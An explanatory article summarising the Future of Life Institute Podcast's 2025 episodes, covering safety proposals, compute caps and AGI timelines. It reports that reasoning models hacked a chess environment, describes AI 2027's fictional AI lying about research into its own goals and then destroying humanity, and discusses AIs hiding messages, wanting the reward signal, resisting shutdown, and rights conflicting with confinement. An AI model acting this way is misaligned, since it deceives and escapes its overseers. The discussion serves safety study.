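# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, January to June 2025

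## What was the podcast, and what did it publish from January to June 2025?

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a series of long interviews about powerful technologies and the catastrophes they might cause. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that works to reduce global catastrophic and existential risk, the chance of a disaster that kills a large part of humanity or ends its future. FLI focuses on AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It gives grants, runs educational projects and advocates to the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. It also created the Asilomar AI Principles, which it describes as one of the earliest and most influential sets of principles for governing AI.

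The podcast has changed several times. The Future of Life Institute's archive page, *Latest Episodes*, holds a 29-part series on AI alignment from 2018 to 2020, 27 episodes on climate change from the autumn of 2019, and eight from 2023 that imagine a world in 2045 where things have gone well. In reviews on the page, listeners still praise Lucas Perry, a previous interviewer. By 2025 the interviewer was Gus Docker, who has a background in philosophy and computer science from the University of Copenhagen. His institute profile, *Gus Docker*, lists him as host and director.

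A typical episode has one guest and runs for one to one and a half hours. It opens with about a minute of the guest's most striking remarks, and then Docker works through a list of topics, which the show notes mark as chapters. He mostly encourages guests to explain their views and seldom debates them. In *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, for instance, he asked the physicist Michael Nielsen why society could not simply adapt to AI as it had to other risky technologies, and when people should stop ignoring predictions of doom, given that ignoring them has usually worked well. Docker is not a sceptic himself, and told Nielsen he would love to see humanity react in time, even if doubters could then say that there had never been a threat.

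FLI campaigns on the questions its guests discuss, which affects how much weight to give its choice of guests. The clearest example is the 13 March episode, in which Docker interviewed Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, about his essay *Keep the Future Human*. FLI also offered more than $100,000 in prizes for creative work that would bring the essay's ideas to more people. But the podcast also gave an hour and a half to Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build the kind of AI that Aguirre wants nobody to build yet.

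It is hard to say how many people listened. In March 2026, the podcast platform Zencastr showed 4,600 plays for *Understanding AI Agents*, the May 2025 interview with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, but the show is also on YouTube, Apple Podcasts and Spotify. Zencastr showed 4,200 plays for the Nielsen episode about two months after release, and 3,700 for the episode with the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot after about one month. Because these counts were taken at different times after release, they can't be used to rank the episodes. They are close enough to suggest a core of regular listeners who play every new episode, though three episodes are weak evidence for that. The figure of 70,000 on some of the Future of Life Institute's episode pages is the number of newsletter subscribers.

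Zencastr also carries machine transcripts, and these need care. The one for the Mowshowitz episode has the host introduce himself as "Gus Stoker".

### The terms guests took for granted

Listeners need to know a few terms to follow most of the conversations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, which some guests call ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

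Compute is the computation that developers use to train or run a model, measured in operations or operations per second. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The timelines that guests argue about are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

### Eighteen episodes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released eighteen episodes in the six months. One podcast directory carries FLI's episode list up to 13 March, and a second carries its episode descriptions from that date on. The second directory lists four of the spring episodes twice, so counting its entries gives too high a total.

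| Date (2025) | Guest | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | David Dalrymple | David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI |
| 24 January | Michael Baggot | Michael Baggot on Superintelligence and Transhumanism from a Catholic Perspective |
| 14 February | Ann Pace | Ann Pace on using Biobanking and Genomic Sequencing to Conserve Biodiversity |
| 27 February | Jeffrey Ladish | Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control |
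| 6 March | Samir Varma | We Created AI. Why Don't We Understand It? |
| 13 March | Anthony Aguirre | Keep the Future Human |
| 21 March | Nicholas Carlini, with Nathan Labenz | Special: Defeating AI Defenses |
| 28 March | Ege Erdil | How Close Are We to AGI? Inside Epoch's GATE Model |
| 4 April | Steven Byrnes | Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous |
| 11 April | Allison Duettmann | How Will We Cooperate with AIs? |
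| 25 April | Jeffrey Ding | Inside China's AI Strategy: Innovation, Diffusion, and US Relations |
| 9 May | Zvi Mowshowitz | Understanding AI Agents: Time Horizons, Sycophancy, and Future Risks |
| 16 May | Jeff Sebo | Will Future AIs Be Conscious? |
| 23 May | Ben Goertzel | Facing Superintelligence |
| 6 June | Michael Nielsen | Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World? |
| 13 June | Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse | AI Timelines and Human Psychology |
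| 20 June | Ed Newton-Rex | Will AI Companies Respect Creators' Rights? |
| 27 June | Daniel Susskind | Preparing for an AI Economy |

From June 2024 to mid-February 2025, the podcast released a new episode about every sixteen days. From 27 February it became nearly weekly, with fifteen episodes in eighteen weeks, missing only the weeks of 18 April, 2 May and 30 May. The thirteen episodes from 13 March onwards total more than eighteen hours.

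The title format changed on the same day as the publishing pace. Earlier titles followed the pattern "[guest] on [topic]". From the Ladish episode on, nearly all titles are a question or a theme, followed by the guest's name in brackets.

The subject matter also narrowed. Docker's guests in the second half of 2024 included a former president of Ireland on leadership and a specialist on cash transfers, and in February 2025 Pace discussed gene banks. Every episode after hers dealt with AI. Together, these changes look like a relaunch for people who browse by topic and don't know the guest.

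Four guests, Dalrymple, Aguirre, Byrnes and Goertzel, talked mostly about how to make powerful AI safe. Another four, Erdil, Mowshowitz, Hastings-Woodhouse and Susskind, talked about how soon it might outperform people and how that would affect work. Ding talked about China, and the other nine guests covered a wider range of topics. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on 3 July, just after the period, to discuss AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress.

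### Minds, rights and a fragile world

In the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Baggot on Superintelligence and Transhumanism from a Catholic Perspective* (2025), Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, discussed how Christian communities deal with advanced AI and with transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He later explained Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ann Pace on using Biobanking and Genomic Sequencing to Conserve Biodiversity* (2025), Pace explained how stored biological samples could help humanity recover from a global catastrophe.

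The next two guests started the run of AI episodes. Ladish works at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control (with Jeffrey Ladish)* (2025), he discussed Palisade's finding that reasoning models can cheat at chess by hacking the game's environment. Varma, a physicist and hedge fund manager, asked in the Future of Life Institute's *We Created AI. Why Don't We Understand It?* (2025) whether AIs could have free will and people could trade with them.

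Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, talked about how attackers get past the defences of machine learning systems. The interview is a cross-post from *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz, and Docker did not conduct it. Labenz's podcast also carried the Ladish episode, under the title *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*.

Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised a worry that conflicts with most of the others. Prism's *Jeff Sebo* (2025) introduces him through his book *The Moral Circle*, which argues for extending moral concern beyond our own species and beyond biological minds. According to the chapter list of the Future of Life Institute's *Will Future AIs Be Conscious?*, he and Docker discussed whether consciousness depends on the material a mind runs on, how it might be measured, and how to act before these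 questions are answered. They also discussed the tension between AI risk and AI consciousness.

Sebo told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with its own podcast, that AI systems might have interests of the sort that generate rights, including interests in life and liberty. A safety researcher who distrusts a system wants to be free to confine it, alter it and switch it off. If the system has anything like these rights, each of those precautions needs a justification that nobody now asks for, but holding back for the sake of a system without them would reduce safety for no benefit. Sebo has co-written a paper on whether AI safety and AI welfare conflict.

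Newton-Rex had resigned from Stability AI, a company best known for its image generator, because it held that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Speaking with Docker, he argued for an approach that respects creators and discussed Fairly Trained, the nonprofit he founded to certify companies that train on material they have the right to use. AI companies often reply that they could never license as much data as they need. Each certificate is slight evidence against that, but it does not show whether anyone could build one of the largest models that way.

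Duettmann, of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, spent the first 25 minutes of her episode on whether AI should be centralised or decentralised. Governments can inspect a handful of large developers, but those developers end up with a great deal of power. If thousands of people run their own systems, no single group can seize control, but no one can call a halt either. Duettmann and Docker then discussed international governance, how people might cooperate with future AIs, and how much capital AI takes. The need for capital may settle whether AI is centralised before anyone gets to choose, because very expensive training favours a few big players.

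Nielsen and Docker came back to the same problem in June when they talked about open models, which anyone can download and run. Docker worried that nobody can recall such a model once it is out. Nielsen said he used to dislike open models too, but if private companies are going to build powerful models anyway, he now wants comparable open ones, so that outsiders can test them as harshly as they like without asking the companies' permission. He agreed that Docker's worry was a significant downside. The biggest models might need a cluster of chips, which would prevent most people from running them, but he called that a stopgap argument because compute keeps getting cheaper.

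Nielsen's main, broader claim was that a deep understanding of nature is inherently dual-use, because it gives people power they can use to build or to destroy. The physics of the early twentieth century led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the first without the second. Hiroshima came only thirteen years after the discovery of the neutron. An AI that is good at science would speed up all discovery, including any discoveries that turn out to be both cheap and devastating. Alignment does not remove this danger, since the American, Russian and Chinese militaries will each align their systems to something different.

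This left Nielsen "pretty negative" about most alignment research. He singled out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. It made models easier to control, but it also turned chatbots into products that consumers liked, which helped draw tens or hundreds of billions of dollars into the race. He compared the field to a swimmer who only lifts weights. "Safety is a property of the system and its complete environment," he said, and he would put the effort into the environment, through monitoring for biological threats, computer security and treaties.

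I expect a critic to start with Nielsen's own examples, several of which ended well. Early jet airliners crashed, and rival manufacturers learned from it. Every state agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the number of nuclear powers nearly stopped growing after the non-proliferation treaty. Nuclear physics is an extreme example of dual-use knowledge, yet bombs have stayed rare because they are hard to make, which Nielsen himself called fortunate. So the danger depends more on cost and access than on knowledge alone. Nielsen thinks AI will put enormously dangerous capabilities in the hands of individuals. His argument rests mostly on this claim, which he offered as an intuition. His closest example was protein design after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and he noted that few new drugs had yet come of it.

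Nielsen was more persuasive on how badly people judge the size of a danger in advance. He suggested that a physicist wondering about nuclear weapons in 1930 might have been unsure of their power by a factor of a hundred thousand or more. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gave another example, the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a thermonuclear bomb. Its designers were experts with a working theory, but they expected six megatons and got fifteen. Nielsen told Docker that there may never be a comparable science for AI, because it would have to predict what people and machines will come to know.

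## How did guests propose to keep powerful AI safe?

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues, roughly, that nobody should build very capable AI until someone can predict how dangerous it will be. He published the essay on 5 March 2025, eight days before his episode, and presents it as his own opinion, compatible with FLI's official position. Dalrymple, Byrnes and Goertzel instead spent their episodes on how to make powerful AI safe if somebody does build it.

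### Aguirre's case against building AGI

Aguirre reads the three letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system takes complex actions without much human oversight. A general one handles a wide range of tasks, including some its developers never trained it for, and an intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was general but by his standard neither autonomous nor intelligent. His "full AGI" has all three properties, at or above the level of top experts, across essentially all cognitive work. This definition is much stricter than the usual one, and he admits that no human meets it.

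The combination matters to Aguirre because it lets a machine take over a whole job. A system that lacks one of the three properties still needs a person to direct it or do the rest of the work. Wages are a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, and Aguirre thinks companies will pay far more to replace an employee than to make one more productive. The same pressure then reaches senior jobs. A chief executive whose rivals rely on AGI advisers will have to rely on one too, and if the advice is always good, the executive will end up only approving it. Meanwhile the AGI, which is better than people at AI research, helps to build its successor. This process ends in a superintelligence that people could control about as well as a fern could control General Motors.

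This story requires no malice or malfunction, which makes it harder to dismiss than a story about a robot revolt. But it assumes that employers are free to hand over any task that a machine does well. Aguirre's footnote on which jobs are replaceable excludes those that carry legal responsibility to outsiders, and a legislature could add more jobs to that category.

Docker spent ten minutes of the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) on why alignment isn't enough. Part of the answer in Aguirre's essay is that nobody knows how to align AI. Developers can train a system to behave well, but a psychopath can also behave well when it suits him, and Aguirre knows of no method for making a machine care. He has no faith in the companies' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. He compares this to a fern charming a first-grader, who writes instructions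 for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Whether the company then serves the fern depends on how its head feels about ferns, and hardly at all on the instructions.

The rest of his answer is stronger, and concerns two political problems that better alignment techniques would not help with. The owner of a perfectly obedient AGI could still use it to replace workers, because that is a permitted use. And if the AGI would be powerful enough to stop every rival from building another, nuclear-armed governments would have a reason to steal it or destroy it before it was finished.

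Aguirre instead wants Tool AI, meaning systems that lack at least one of the three properties or that people can demonstrably control. For him, demonstrating control requires a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He thinks several limited systems could work together on a hard problem, so long as people could follow what passed between them and no single system came close to AGI.

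But the properties are hard to keep apart. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Elsewhere he gives a 90% chance that known techniques, such as wrapping software around a language model, will bring machine agency up to human level. If he is right, adding such software could turn the best chatbots from tools into autonomous agents.

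### Caps, liability and licences

The essay proposes four measures. The simplest is accounting, in which developers would report the compute used for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Aguirre next proposed hard caps of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ per second for running a system. No model had reached the training cap when he wrote. By his estimate, 1,000 Nvidia H100s, then a common AI chip, perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore perform about 10²⁰ and reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Chips in real training runs manage perhaps 40% of their peak speed, so it would actually take about 290 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need nearly 32 years even at full speed. The training cap would therefore affect only companies that can put tens of thousands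 of chips on a single run, not universities or small firms.

The third measure is liability. A company that builds or runs a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. The law already treats owners of wild animals this way. Every firm involved in making the system would be liable, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face ordinary liability, as would those who stayed at or below a tenth of the caps or could show that their system was safe. Aguirre hopes that companies will then choose not to build full AGI. But he doesn't think the threat of lawsuits can prevent a catastrophe, so he also proposes licensing in five tiers.

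| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on that risk, plus a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
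| 4 | Anything above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This proposal does not ban AGI outright. A developer who could guarantee its safety might get a tier 3 licence, though nobody can offer such a guarantee today. Some existing models may already fall in this tier. In *Safeguarded AI*, a British research plan from May 2026, Ammann mentions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that might have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. This suggests the model is strong in all three properties, at least for programming.

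### Would the plan hold?

Compute governance developed around training, but reasoning models get some of their ability from computing for longer when they answer. Docker and Aguirre discussed whether that undermines the approach. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had made the question topical, but Aguirre writes that R1 does not affect his core claims. His answer to reasoning models is his second cap, which limits speed. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would have needed about 10²⁰ operations per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person, and he sets the cap at exactly that speed. To close a loophole, he also counts all the computation that went into a model, so a large model's total counts toward that of a small model trained on its answers.

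The cap works better against one model that thinks slowly and deeply than against many models running at once. By the essay's figures, a GPT-4-class model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to read and write at human speed, so a single system under the cap could run 10,000 to 100,000 copies at once.

Aguirre would rely on the chip supply chain for enforcement, because a few firms dominate it. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a handful of other firms design them. Chips could carry locks like the ones that disable a stolen phone, and would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing permission. Their location could also be checked. A chip that answers a signed message within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. He tells people worried about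 surveillance that the regulator would see how much computation took place but nothing about its content.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, then after five years a run of 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 took, would achieve what 10²⁷ achieves now. He accepts that a cap would then not stay useful for long. Regulators could lower it, but they would soon be policing much smaller clusters. He defends the plan as a way to buy time.

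Aguirre also responds to the objection that if America stops, China won't. He says this wrongly assumes that AGI is a prize, because he thinks whoever builds it will lose control of it. The two governments would each have to conclude that independently, as Washington and Moscow each concluded that they could not win a nuclear war. Only then would a treaty and an inspection agency make sense, to assure each side that the other was not cheating. He admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing technologies they badly want. His plan therefore depends on both governments not wanting AGI, but a government that thinks it can control AGI will still want it.

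Aguirre thinks tools can deliver nearly everything people hope to get from AGI, because the world already has millions of scientists who could use them. If something does turn out to need AGI, humanity can build it later, when it is safe, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die every year, and a cure that comes a decade late would not help them. Aguirre calls the delay a real loss. Whether it is worth it depends on how likely disaster is, and someone who puts the risk at 1% should be much less sure than Aguirre is.

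When Aguirre returned to the podcast in May 2026, he had widened his argument. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he discussed *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays about four races: for attention, for emotional attachment, for automation and for superintelligence. The 2025 essay had treated attention-grabbing AI as one of the manageable risks of tools, but the new series put it first, ahead of superintelligence. The series builds on the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a January meeting in New Orleans and describes threats to childhood, family and faith. Politics probably explains part of the change, since many more people worry about children using chatbots than about recursive self-improvement. Purpose-built tools, liability and international cooperation remain from the earlier plan,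 and the episode's description adds limits on who can access powerful systems. The description doesn't mention numerical caps, but it is too short to show that he has dropped them.

### Dalrymple: put it in a box and check the proof

Until 2026 Dalrymple ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. He described it in the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025). The scheme is a way to get useful work out of an AI while assuming it is untrustworthy.

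People first write a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters, such as a power grid. They add a safety specification, for instance that a new control system must not raise the chance of a blackout by more than a tiny amount compared with doing nothing. A powerful AI, sealed off from the outside, then designs the control system and writes a proof that the design meets the specification. Finding the proof might take a superintelligence, but a small, trusted program can check it. Nothing leaves the sealed system unless the proof passes.

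A devious AI might still hide something in a design that passes. In The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple used a face mask to explain how to prevent this. Engineers would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was correct. The AI would then have no choices left in which to hide a message. He estimated that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5 to 12% of GDP.

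Dalrymple and Docker also spent half an hour discussing flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposal to build a tamper-resistant processor into AI chips. The processor would check whether each computation follows agreed rules, which the parties could update later. Aguirre's caps would need something similar.

One objection is that the world is too messy to write down. Labenz put a version of it to Dalrymple, saying that if you don't trust an AI and use a world model to prove it safe, you then have to trust the world model. Dalrymple answered that good scientific theories are short, even when the engineering built on them is very complicated. He said thousands of scientists could audit the theories, and the proof checker could check the rest. The model also doesn't have to predict the future in detail. It might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even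 though it can't predict the weather in 15 years.

That is convincing for power grids and drug factories, where the physics is settled. It is much less convincing for the harms that worry Aguirre, such as mass persuasion or the slow transfer of decisions to machines, because nobody has a short theory of how a society reacts. Even in engineering, the remaining errors will tend to be in the specification. Ammann agrees that as machines take over the proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and that those are what they most need to check.

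The programme has changed a great deal since the episode. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He cancelled a plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the scheme, because he thought ordinary models would soon have most of the skills it needed. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. In spring 2026 he handed the programme to Nora Ammann and became a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's applied work now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

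Dalrymple has also changed his mind about his original plan, which needed every country with enough compute to agree to use AI only in boxes like his. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he still thinks the method is technically possible but that the agreement is out of reach, largely because China is working to make its own advanced chips. If so, Aguirre's treaty would also be hard to reach, although Dalrymple thinks the two powers could still agree to keep the most dangerous models away from the public. He now expects some rogue AIs and a larger number of good ones, which could use his proof tools to show each other that they are trustworthy and then work together on defence.

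He put the chance of AI catastrophe above 70% in 2022 and puts it below 5% now, mainly because recent models have struck him as wise in long philosophical conversations. He says he can't pass this evidence on to others, which is a reason to be cautious about adopting his estimate. A model trained on what thoughtful people write would sound wise whether or not it cared about anything, the same concern Aguirre raised with his example of a psychopath.

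### Byrnes: find out what makes people care

Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, wants to know what psychopaths lack. His 2022 series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, explains the theory behind his 4 April episode. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex and makes up more than nine-tenths of the human brain, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds its understanding of the world from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely set by the genes. It makes pain feel bad and food feel good, and Byrnes thinks it also makes most people care how others feel.

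A brain-like AGI would have a learning system similar to the human brain's, but programmers would have to write the steering system themselves. Byrnes thinks this is dangerous because the learning system gets better at pursuing whatever the steering system rewards, and intelligence alone doesn't produce compassion. If programmers reward only results, he expects the AGI to be competent and ruthless.

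Byrnes sees two ways forward. In what he calls controlled AGI, programmers choose the machine's drives so that it wants only what they intend, such as completing an assigned task. But a reward has to depend on something the program can detect, and a clever machine may come to want the reward signal itself, or the appearance of success. In social-instinct AGI, programmers copy the circuits behind human sympathy and guilt. We know these circuits can work, since most people are decent to each other most of the time. But neuroscientists don't yet know how they operate, and human social instincts also include envy and the urge to dominate. A machine with instincts like ours might well object to being switched off. Both approaches depend on unfinished research, and Byrnes works mostly on reverse-engineering the social instincts.

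All of this matters most if AGI resembles a brain more than a language model, as Byrnes expects. If AGI comes from language models first, the human steering system is a less direct guide, because these models learn much of their behaviour by imitating human text.

### Goertzel: bring it up well

On 23 May, Docker asked Goertzel, who wants AGI built, whether alignment is achievable. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), Goertzel argued that an AGI will probably hold human values sincerely if it learns them through experience before it reaches human-level intelligence. He doesn't expect anyone to prove this or to control an AGI permanently. He therefore cares a great deal about the work an AGI does while it is developing, and would rather it taught children and cared for patients than sold advertising or fought wars. He also wants many people to run it, so that no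 company or army can shape its development alone.

Neither Goertzel nor Aguirre believes that people could keep a superintelligence under control. For Aguirre, that is a reason not to build one. Goertzel thinks parents are in much the same position and have children anyway. But a human child is born with the steering system Byrnes describes, and parents have thousands of generations of evidence that raising one usually works, while nobody has ever raised an AGI.

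Goertzel also predicts in his paper that an AGI that starts with human-like values and keeps rewriting itself should end up roughly where people would if they kept upgrading their own minds. Many transhumanists would welcome that, but Aguirre would see it as another way of losing the human future he wants to protect.

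## How soon did guests expect AI to outperform people?

Safety plans like these take years to carry out, and the podcast's guests disagreed about how much time is left. When Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to Docker in the summer of 2025, his best guess was that AI would begin to take over its own development in 2028 or 2029. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, thought that progress would probably slow around 2030 and that machines might need another decade or more to do all human work. Both expected enormous change, but Kokotajlo thought it would start inside a few AI companies, while Erdil thought it would come through the whole economy.

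### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They meant it as a forecast, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo's record gave people a reason to take it seriously. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the years up to 2026, which Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what happened. OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

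The story has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do a very good programmer's job on its own, faster and more cheaply. About six months later, an AI can do everything the best AI researchers do. A couple of months after that, its successor is far better than any human researcher, and within another month or two, an AI is far better than people at everything. The whole sequence takes about a year, though Kokotajlo thinks it could go five times faster or several times slower.

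Partway through, OpenBrain's staff discover that their AI has been lying about research into its own inner workings, probably because that research could expose its real goals. The news leaks, and a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the "race" ending, the company presses on, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker model whose written reasoning people can trust. It loses a few months and humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. The first draft had only the race ending. The slowdown ending was added later to work out what success might look like in the same world.

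### What Kokotajlo told Docker

Kokotajlo's own episode, *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)*, appeared on 3 July 2025, just after the half-year. Docker asked how AI could make research go hundreds of times faster. Kokotajlo said the multiplier compares research done with AI to research done by people alone from the same starting point. In the scenario, it is about 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, and as much as 2,000 for more advanced AIs. If human researchers would exhaust a line of improvement in a few decades, the AIs would exhaust it in a few weeks, but that doesn't mean every trend gets 2,000 times steeper.

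AI 2027 bases its dates on guesses about how long human scientists would need for each step without more chips, divided by the multiplier. The guesses are 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, and another 95 to reach general superintelligence. At 25 times human speed, 19 years becomes nine months, and less in practice because the multiplier keeps rising. At 2,000 times, 95 years becomes 17 days. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the 19 and the 95 are intuitions. He prefers them to guessing the final dates directly because people have at least some experience of how fast ordinary science moves.

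Docker also asked whether a shortage of chips would slow progress. Kokotajlo argued that a modest rack of chips could in principle run a mind as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's, since von Neumann's brain was small and learned from very little data. This is a decent argument that much better algorithms exist, but it gives little evidence about how many experiments researchers would have to run to find them, and therefore how many chips they would need.

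Kokotajlo mainly recommended transparency, with companies publishing what their internal models can do, which goals they are trying to give them, and why they believe their alignment methods work, with the assumptions spelled out. By his rough count, 700 people in the world have spent at least a year on how to control very advanced AI, and about 70 are really good at it. Any one company might have ten people on the problem, all subject to the same groupthink and incentives. Publication would let experts outside the company look for mistakes. It would also make it harder for a chief executive to give secret orders to a very powerful AI. As a small-scale precedent, he cited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which he recalled had hidden instructions not to criticise Musk or Donald Trump.

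He calls his method iterative forecasting. The team wrote down what they expected in the first few months, treated it as settled, and asked what would happen next. When a step looked silly, they went back and changed it. In one draft, the United States crippled China's AI project with cyberattacks, but they changed this after deciding that China would have tightened its security by then. They spent almost a year on the scenario, got comments from about a hundred people, and ran war games in which about ten players acted as presidents, companies and AIs.

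The method's weakness, Kokotajlo said, is that every extra step makes the whole story less likely. Ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have about an 11% chance of all coming true. In his 2021 post, he had expected governments and technology companies to adopt AI censorship faster than they did, and he learned from this that people may take a long time to do something even when they can and have a reason to. That is also a good reason to doubt how fast events move in AI 2027.

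### The argument about the curve

A separate forecast supports the date of the first milestone, and critics have focused mostly on this forecast. It uses time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. Kokotajlo said the scenario was nearly finished when METR published these findings. His team then fitted a curve in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before.

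If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, the second takes about six months, the third about five, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 7 ÷ 0.15, or about 47 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in early 2029. If every doubling took seven months, it would never become infinite. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date, so a model that began at one minute would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that began at an hour.

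titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code behind the forecast. The writer, a computational physicist, found many faults, and thought most of them survived an update that Lifland released in June. *The practical value of flawed models*, a broadly sympathetic response, agreed that the accelerating curve lacked justification, and its author had already set the chance of such growth to about zero when trying out the code. On the other side, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. The scenario's authors replied that theirs was the least bad model they knew of, and that publishing it had let titotal find its flaws. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't give anyone much reason to trust the dates.

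On the podcast, Kokotajlo said his timelines had been "lengthening slightly", from 2027 to 2028 or perhaps 2029. The AI Futures Project revised its model again in December 2025, and in July 2026 it published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it describes as a recommendation. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even with this delay, only 8% of Americans in the scenario do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

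### Erdil's case for a slower and broader change

Erdil's episode, *How Close Are We to AGI?*, came out on 28 March, six days before AI 2027. In it, he explained GATE, an economic model he and his colleagues at Epoch AI had built.

GATE works as a loop. Investors pay for chips and research, which raises effective compute, meaning raw computation adjusted for better software. If new software halves the computation a task needs, each chip counts double. Each tenfold rise in effective compute lets AI do perhaps another 10 or 20% of the economy's tasks. Output then grows, and investors can put some of it into more chips and factories, which restarts the loop. An earlier model by Tom Davidson used fixed rules for how much people invest. GATE instead calculates the best investment given what people believe, so a user can ask how much people should spend if they see only a 10% chance that AI can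 ever do everything.

On the model's default settings, full automation takes 10¹⁶ times 10²⁰, or 10³⁶, effective operations in training and arrives in 10 to 15 years, with large economic effects after three or four. That is about 50 billion times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. Erdil estimated that software improves about threefold a year. At that rate, software progress alone would take 22 years to close the gap, so the model's shorter timeline also depends on more spending and better chips. He warned against treating any of this as a prediction. He finds the model useful mostly because people don't notice that their views about software, chips and investment, which each sound moderate, together imply very fast automation.

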